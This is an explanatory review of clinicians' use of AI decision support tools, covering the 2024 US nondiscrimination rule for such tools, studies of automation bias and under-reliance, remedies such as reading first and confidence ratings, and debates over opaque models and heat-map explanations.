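Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a rule that applies this ban to decision tools. The text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids providers to discriminate through such tools. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

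According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, the definition of these tools includes non-automated ones, so a paper scoring chart counts. Software for scheduling, billing or staffing doesn't count if it has no bearing on clinical decisions. The guide adds that HHS doesn't specify how often a provider must assess a tool for bias.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which are a poor guide to their outputs. A hospital would have had to list the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, but a hospital that looked only for race among the inputs would have missed the problem. A model that reads scans and receives no personal details would fall outside this duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The definition of these tools seems wide enough to include chatbots, but a hospital can't assess one that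 its doctors use privately.

The rule was still in force in late 2026, though its enforcement is uncertain. Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. At that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that HHS had reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website, which made its intentions less clear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among them. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining protections for sex.

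A more serious change may have come in the autumn. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that a new HHS rule ended the use of disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever its authors intended. Most biased models cause harm this way. The decision tools rule rests on a different law, but that law takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. If investigators had to prove intent, they would struggle with a case like the cost algorithm, whose developers had deliberately left race out.

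## Trust and reliance: following a tool too much or too little

A clinician who knows how accurate a tool is, and for which patients, still has to decide what to do with its output. People often call this a question of trust, a word that covers three different things. *Trust* itself is an attitude, and Strong and colleagues use it to mean a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty because of what one expects from the system. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, which it can have even if nobody trusts it. *Reliance* is what the clinician does, which may be to follow the output, check it or ignore it.

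Clinicians can distrust a tool and still follow it, for instance because the clinic is running an hour late. Researchers have mostly studied trust as an attitude. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, 41 of them by asking people. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 papers, found that clinicians' attitudes towards AI predicted how often they accepted its recommendations. But in one of the experiments below, radiologists thought less of advice when they believed it came from AI, yet relied on it just as much.

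### Can a machine be trusted at all?

Some philosophers think that trust is the wrong word for machines. *Before and beyond trust* sets out a common account in which trusting someone to do something involves believing that they have the knowledge and skill to do it and that they mean you well. Trusting them makes you vulnerable to them, and you may feel betrayed if they fail you. A doctor whose colleague promised to chase a blood result and went home instead has reason to feel betrayed. If the laboratory's computer lost the result, the doctor would be annoyed but wouldn't think the computer had behaved badly. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* draws the same distinction between betrayal and disappointment.

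Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argued that clinicians and patients can rely on AI systems, and that the systems can be reliable, but that nobody can properly trust them. Hatherley feared that trust in clinical relationships would decline if patients had to depend on such systems for medical decisions. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, came to a similar view after reviewing the main theories of trust. Some require the trusted party to have feelings, others require it to be answerable for its actions, and AI meets neither condition. AI does satisfy the "rational" account, on which trust is roughly a reasoned expectation of performance, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance.

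Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows for trustworthy medical AI, so Hatherley's conclusion depends on the account one chooses. *Intentional machines* argues that AI systems embody intentions by technical means, and that it makes sense to ask about those intentions as well as reliability and competence. Clinicians have reason to ask about intentions, given Char and colleagues' worry about tools that steer doctors towards a developer's products. Hatherley could answer that the intentions belong to the developer, so the developer is the one to trust or distrust. That seems right, but clinicians would still have much the same questions to ask.

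Other philosophers define trust as reliance with little monitoring, and on that definition people can trust a machine. This settles the argument by definition, but it highlights the practical question of when a clinician can safely stop checking.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose a tool reads 100 scans as normal or abnormal and gets 85 right. A clinician who sees each output might respond like this:

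| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 75 (correct) | 10 (under-reliance) | 85 |
| Tool wrong | 6 (over-reliance) | 9 (correct) | 15 |

The clinician makes 84 correct decisions, one fewer than the tool would have made alone. A hospital might conclude that its staff should trust the tool more. The next table compares a campaign to raise trust with training that teaches the clinician which kinds of scan the tool gets wrong.

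| | Outputs followed | Good advice overridden | Bad advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 81 | 10 | 6 | 84 |
| After a campaign to raise trust | 95 | 3 | 13 | 84 |
| After learning where the tool fails | 83 | 5 | 3 | 92 |

The campaign would look like a success in a survey of trust, and the clinician would follow 14 more outputs, but seven of those would be right and seven wrong, so the number of correct decisions wouldn't change. The training would prevent eight errors while hardly changing how often the clinician follows the tool. A hospital that wants better decisions should therefore aim for clinicians who can tell good outputs from bad ones, and their average level of trust is a poor guide to that.

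In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them. In another 48, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31.

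Physicians ignored good advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for bad advice 17 times. Over-reliance gets more attention, but under-reliance led physicians to miss more correct answers here. The counts also imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, which is better than the physicians did with its help. That doesn't mean that doctors should simply obey such a model in a clinic, where they don't choose from a fixed list of answers. Comparing the counts also treats all errors as equal, and some of the 17 might have done more harm than several of the 61.

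### Why clinicians stop checking

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice and no longer looking for evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. It needn't come from laziness, because the more accurate a tool is, the less often a check finds an error and the more tempting it is to stop checking. Suppose that checking an output takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If the tool is wrong once in five cases, the clinician finds an error for every ten minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in a hundred, finding one takes more than three hours.

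In focus groups held for *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, one clinician said of heart ultrasound software that "the AI has become so good that we let it take over", although clinicians there still did the examination themselves. A participant in another group was unenthusiastic about a colonoscopy tool, which they remembered as slower than the human. Both were judging from experience, and neither mentioned a validation study.

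*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* uses the term "naïve trust" for relying on a technology only because it has worked so far. A long run of good results is decent evidence that a model will work for similar patients, but it is little evidence that the model will work for a patient who has had part of a lung removed if it has never seen such an X-ray.

Pressure of work makes clinicians less likely to check a tool's output, and those working at the edge of their expertise are also the least able to spot an error. The registered protocol of a Pakistani trial, on MedPath, lists time constraints, fatigue on long shifts and financial incentives that reward speed among these pressures. People interviewed about clinicians' confidence in AI by Health Education England, then the body that trained NHS staff, warned that junior clinicians and non-specialists may accept a tool's support too readily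 because they have to make decisions about conditions they seldom see. They also suggested that clinicians short of time, especially at the edge of their expertise, may prefer a decisive answer to a probability.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to corroborate. This is a good reason to worry most about outputs of "normal". A radiologist can check a spot the software has marked by looking at it, but can only find one it missed by reading the whole scan, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The mistake may come to light a year later in another clinic, so the radiologist never learns of it. This is more an argument than a finding, because the best-known experiments didn't isolate false reassurance.

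One study suggests that experience with AI will not by itself make doctors more careful. In *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 German physicians, mostly radiologists, in 2021 and early 2022. Those who knew AI best were the least sceptical, perhaps because familiarity had removed unfounded fears or because enthusiasts had sought AI out. When the researchers later interviewed 13 other physicians, dependency and negligence emerged as a theme.

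*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. Some changed the grade because the software pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it over their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the software. The paper calls this "passive reassurance" because the resident feels surer without looking at the image again.

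### What happens when the advice is wrong

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and diagnostic advice. Of these physicians, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

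Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no difference to how often they got the diagnosis right. Neither the radiologists nor the other physicians were good at rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. This suggests that much of what people call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague.

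Gaube and colleagues also sorted the physicians by how they handled the wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others gave a wrong diagnosis both times, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others resisted both times. Each physician received only two pieces of wrong advice, so these results don't show that some doctors are gullible and others critical. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each one, about a quarter would fail twice and a quarter would succeed twice by luck alone, which is close to what happened. None of the characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible. A hospital shouldn't use evidence like this to sort its staff into safe and unsafe users.

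In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
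|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' practice, got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the percentages to ordinary practice, because the tool was simulated. Its error rate was also high, at 12 cases out of 40. The effect could be weaker in a clinic, where a real woman depends on the result, or stronger, because a tool that errs once in a hundred cases gives readers much less reason to stay alert.

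Both experiments are also limited because every physician received advice on every case, so the drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, separated the two effects by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. False alarms cut the share of scans rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. The share didn't change among very experienced readers. The contrast with Dratsch's experts may mean little with only nine readers, but experts may also find it easier to dismiss a false mark, which they can inspect, than a wrong grade.

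More recent experiments have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

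Physicians offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases, which would mean about 28 points on the three flawed cases if the harm was confined to them. The correct diagnosis was the physicians' first choice in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. Twenty hours of training and the freedom to ignore the model were therefore not enough to prevent the harm. The trial doesn't show how much the training helped, because every participant had it.

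Doctors who agree with wrong advice might have made the same error without it, as a Spanish simulation shows. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its possible diagnoses in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

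Most of the agreement therefore came from cases that misled both the doctors and the software. The remaining 17 points may be automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the assistant helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations, compared with 62.3% of unassisted ones. However, the unassisted doctors had no reference sources, which favors the assistant in the comparison, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

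Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare for consultations. A computer did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who hadn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't copying the model. This is reassuring about copying, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

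### Gaining too little from a better tool

Clinicians can also do worse by giving a tool too little weight. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources, such as medical reference sites. They had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

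Goh and colleagues suggested that differences in prompting may explain this. They had refined their own prompt and gave the model each complete case, whereas the physicians, many of whom had hardly used a chatbot, asked whatever occurred to them. The researchers also warned against concluding that the model should diagnose patients unsupervised. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts in these cases, which is a large part of making a diagnosis in practice.

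Prompting can't explain the same result in radiology, where nobody has to write a prompt. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The model ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet on average its help didn't make them more accurate. Radiologists gave its output too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiology societies describe a related tendency called algorithmic aversion. But radiologists followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, so they evidently don't have one fixed attitude to AI that a hospital could simply strengthen or weaken.

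Later trials with language models found bigger gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that 58 physicians in Pakistan completed after training in AI. Those with access to a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The researchers present this as evidence for training, but both groups had been trained, so the trial measured the effect of having the model. The physicians without a model scored far below Goh's American physicians, so they had much more room to improve. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

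*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a workflow that required no skill in prompting. Seventy American physicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after consulting it, against a baseline of 75%. The model alone scored slightly higher than either group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

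The workflow probably accounts for some of the improvement, since a similar model added almost nothing in Goh's trial. But the 75% is the second group's score on their own first answers, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management decisions but took longer.

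### Which remedies work

Reading first means that clinicians record their own opinion before they see the tool's. Gaube and colleagues give a sensible reason for it: doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case, and seeing a tool's answer first may lead them to look for signs that it is right. The results so far are disappointing. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two orders, but physicians who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the model was wrong.

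Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, though, so their trial provides little evidence on whether reading first protects clinicians from bad advice, which is its main purpose. They also noticed that the model seemed to lean towards the physician's answer when it was included with the case, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot should give it the case without their own diagnosis. Reading first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output. A hospital could use those records and the eventual diagnoses to fill in the two-by-two table for its own staff, and the records might also matter to a jury.

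The acute-care staff in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* preferred alerts they could opt into, though they were reacting to mock-ups. Showing advice only on request would reduce interruptions, but it may not stop clinicians from following wrong advice. The Pakistani physicians chose whether to consult GPT-4o, and errors in its advice still harmed their diagnoses.

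General warnings are the weakest remedy, because a notice that the output may contain errors applies equally to every output. It can lower trust without helping anyone pick out the bad ones. Training probably works better when it is about a particular tool. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting new users practise on selected cases that show the tool's strengths and weaknesses. This resembles the training in the invented example above, but it is an untested proposal.

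A warning about a specific output is more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green-to-red traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

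That is the best evidence for any remedy here, and the remedy would be easy to apply, but the trial can't show which half of it worked. Researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may catch those more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would reassure the doctor about a wrong answer.

Many tools could display a confidence level for each output, as Dratsch recommends in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The benefit depends on how well those levels are calibrated. Suppose that 15 of 100 outputs are wrong and the tool marks 20 as doubtful. If 10 of the errors are among those 20, a clinician who checks only them catches two thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work. If only three are, checking those 20 is no better than checking 20 at random, and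 the clinician will probably feel safer than before. Health Education England notes that poor calibration is common in deep neural networks, and advises developers to demonstrate good calibration before clinicians use confidence levels to judge an output. It also describes tools that warn when a patient is unlike those in the training data, which would help with a patient who has had part of a lung removed.

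Cited sources can mislead in the same way. When the model was wrong in Chanda's study, physicians who thought a citation supported its answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The physicians weren't randomly assigned to see good or bad citations, so some may have found a citation convincing because they already doubted their own answer. Still, a citation seems to be a poor safeguard unless the reader checks that the source supports the answer.

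The most drastic option is to withhold uncertain outputs. Some of Health Education England's interviewees would rather a tool gave no opinion than an uncertain one. Rajpurkar's results support this preference, since AI helped most when the clinician was unsure and the model was confident, and uncertain recommendations made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

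This scheme would probably prevent much over-reliance, but a clinician who is sure and wrong would never see the advice that might have helped. The remaining outputs would also be more reliable, so clinicians would have even less reason to check them. A hospital that adopts the scheme should have clinicians read a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the output. Otherwise, it may not find out when the model's confidence is no longer justified.

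## How much a clinician must understand about a model

Most remedies for over-reliance assume that clinicians know something about the tool they are using. Writers on medical ethics disagree about what clinicians need to know, partly because "understanding a model" can mean three things. These meanings are easiest to distinguish in an example, such as a sepsis score that has just set off an alert.

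| What the clinician might know | In the case of the alert |
|---|---|
| How the model computes | It multiplies each vital sign and blood result by a weight and combines the results |
| Why it gave this output | This patient's fast pulse and high white cell count raised the score most |
| For whom it works, and how well | About one in nine flagged patients at this hospital has sepsis, and scores from the first hour are unreliable |

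The last row is the model's track record, which a hospital can measure for any model. If the model is a short formula, a clinician with patience could also learn what is in the other two rows. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) explain in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that even the designers of a deep neural network can't trace the reasoning behind its output. Such a network may contain millions of weights, and a doctor would learn nothing from reading them.

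Researchers call a model like this opaque, or a "black box". *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) borrows a distinction between this kind of opacity and two others, which come from company secrecy and from users' lack of technical training. Publishing a secret formula or teaching users statistics can address those two, but neither would make a large network readable.

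### The argument against opaque models

The case for keeping opaque models out of medicine runs roughly as follows.

1. A clinician must be able to justify a decision to the patient and to colleagues.
2. Justifying a decision means giving reasons for it.
3. An opaque model gives an output without reasons.
4. A clinician who acts on an opaque model's output therefore can't justify the decision, and shouldn't use the model.

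Hatherley and colleagues call this the justification problem. They also worry that clinicians who can't follow a model's reasoning may be unable to detect bias in the model, and that they have no rational way to settle the matter when they disagree with its output.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the word "reasons" changes meaning between the second and the third. In the second, it means reasons to believe that the patient is ill and that the treatment will help, which is what a patient wants when she asks for a justification. In the third, it means an account of how the model reached its output, which an opaque model lacks. Doctors act every day on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't describe, and they justify this by how often the tests are right.

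Doctors also sometimes prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue should stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of trials showed that the theory was false.

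Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that good evidence of an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its results, even if nobody can see how it reached them. They caution that a justified belief that a patient has cancer does not settle whether to give chemotherapy, which also depends on what the patient wants and can tolerate.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept part of this but find the comparison with aspirin too reassuring. Aspirin keeps working the same way, but an algorithm can become unreliable when the world around it changes. They imagine a model that correctly treats patients from one postal district as likely to have severe cancer because of a toxic factory there. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may go on rating people from that district as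 severe cases, and some of them may have surgery they don't need. They think only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment, because nobody sees what would have happened without the operation.

Their other main worry is hidden value judgements. A model that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a built-in assumption about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can find and question. This is a strong objection to opaque models that recommend treatments, and a weaker one to models that only estimate a risk. Even then, much of what a clinician needs is a plain statement of what the developers trained the model to predict. The doctors who used the cost algorithm in Obermeyer's study needed to know that it predicted spending, and they could have been told that without seeing inside it.

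The comparison with drugs also justifies using an opaque model only when the evidence for it is of a similar standard. Drugs come into use through trials, and few models have been through one.

### When the clinician and the model disagree

A model's track record is least helpful when a clinician disagrees with it. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a clinician 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree 26 times on average. The model will be right in 18 of those (0.9 × 0.2) and the clinician in 8 (0.1 × 0.8), so the model is right in 69% of the disagreements.

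That is a good reason to think again, but the clinician is still right nearly a third of the time and can't tell from the overall figure which cases those are. It often helps to know what information the model had. If the clinician's doubt comes from something outside the model's inputs, such as what the patient said ten minutes ago, the 69% no longer applies. A list of the inputs is enough for this, and the clinician doesn't need to know how the model combines them.

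How much a clinician needs to know about a tool depends on what it does. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* calls for much more insight into software that gives a diagnosis or a prognosis than into software that outlines a heart chamber on a scan. A doctor can see whether an outline is right, so the workings hardly matter, but with a diagnosis or prognosis there is nothing on the screen to check. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds the case against black boxes compelling for tools that act autonomously, but not for every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

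### How a heat map or a list of factors is made

Many developers have tried to make up for a model's opacity by adding a second program, which examines the finished model from outside and produces an explanation people can read. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation because it comes after the model's output.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. In the simplest version, the computer calculates how much the model's score for, say, pneumonia would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels that matter most. Grad-CAM, the most common method in studies with clinicians, does a similar calculation near the end of the network, where each unit covers a patch of the image, so its maps show blurry areas of colour. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example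 of a model that detects left bundle branch block, a fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart. A good map for this model should highlight the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat.

For risk scores, the explanation is usually a list of factors. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among those factors. If the average predicted risk of deterioration is 10% and a model that uses only lactate and age gives a patient 30%, SHAP divides the 20-point difference between lactate and age.

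| What the model knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing (average patient) | 10% |
| Age only | 12% |
| Lactate only | 18% |
| Both | 30% |

Lactate adds 8 points if it enters the model first and 18 if it enters after age, so SHAP credits lactate with the average, 13 points. Age adds 2 points if it enters first and 12 if it enters after lactate, which averages 7. The two averages add up to the 20 points to be explained, and the clinician sees "lactate +13, age +7".

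The list accurately describes the model, but it does not show that lowering the lactate would lower the patient's risk or that the 30% figure is correct.

### The "false hope"

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that current methods of explaining a model's output are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They advise against requiring such explanations and recommend putting the effort into thorough validation instead.

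A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model, but the clinician has to guess what the model detected there. A red patch over the lower right lung might mean that the model picked up an infection, a drain or a difference in exposure. Doctors will naturally assume it was whatever finding would make sense to a doctor. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, complains that these maps "[do] not explain anything except where the network is looking".

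An explanation of a model may not match the model. Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that explanations can shift after tiny changes to the input and can contradict each other. Hatherley and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. Durán and Jongsma note that the explaining program can be as opaque as the model, which leaves the clinician with two opaque systems instead of one.

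Even a perfect explanation would show only why the model gave its answer, and a model can have understandable reasons for a wrong answer. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing the model better.

These objections are much weaker when a developer is checking a model before release. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that had learned to treat a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Similar checks revealed that many models for spotting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable machine, which staff use for sicker patients. An auditor who finds that marker highlighted on 300 of 1,000 maps has much more evidence about the model than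 a doctor looking at one map.

Hatherley and colleagues also defend the use of explanations in patient care. They argue that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that we rely on them anyway. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI came with heat maps than without. The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing, since a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question. The experiment is better evidence, because it shows that explanations can help people who already know what a lesion looks like.

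### A biased model with its bias on display

If explanations protect patients, they should do so when a model is visibly using the wrong information. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023.

According to The Hospitalist, the study's 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Two cases had no AI, to establish a baseline, and six came with a model's predictions. For 226 of the clinicians, the predictions included heat maps.

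Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

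| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. Michigan Engineering shows one such case, in which the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs of a patient without pneumonia and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

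Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obvious and was surprised that they made so little difference. The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average and were not radiologists, who might have read the maps better. But on a ward, hospital doctors and nurse practitioners receive these predictions, often before a radiologist has reported on the X-ray. The study did not train participants to read the maps, so it can't show whether an hour of training would have helped.

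### What later studies found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and clinicians considered the explanations useful in 20 of the 22 that assessed usefulness. Accuracy improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it, but the better studies were less encouraging. Two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

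In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when a heat map accompanied it. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse. Another study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer cases, and more detail made the system harder to understand and lowered accuracy. In a third, 45 emergency physicians used a chest X-ray model with heat maps during ordinary shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

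Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found they did, two found they made the problem worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two successful explanations used unusual formats. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers think these formats work because they make clinicians compare things, whereas clinicians can just glance at a heat map. This is plausible, but the two studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

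The largest study in favour of examples had 118 participants and compared heat maps with altered images that showed what would have changed the model's answer. The altered images scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't experts, though, and satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. The review also found no study that measured patients' outcomes or followed clinicians over time.

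Hospitals should not rely on heat maps for safety. A hospital may still want them for specialists who can check the highlighted spot, but it shouldn't accept a weaker model or skip a validation because the explanations look good. A model that people can read is a better choice than an opaque one that performs equally well, because staff can check its rules directly, as the researchers did with asthma and pneumonia.

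### The cerebral palsy model

The argument about opacity is hardest when an unexplained model seems to be better than the doctors. Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues heard an example in workshops they held in early 2023 with 20 people developing a stroke tool in a European project (*Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine*, 2025). They asked participants for stories about ethical problems with AI, and one clinician described a model for detecting cerebral palsy in infants that could "find cases that doctors don't find". Nobody used it because nobody could explain it. The clinician gave two reasons for this, protection against misuse and the expectation that the model would not pass medical device regulation. But the clinician also said that leaving it unused meant missing children with cerebral palsy, "which I think is unethical".

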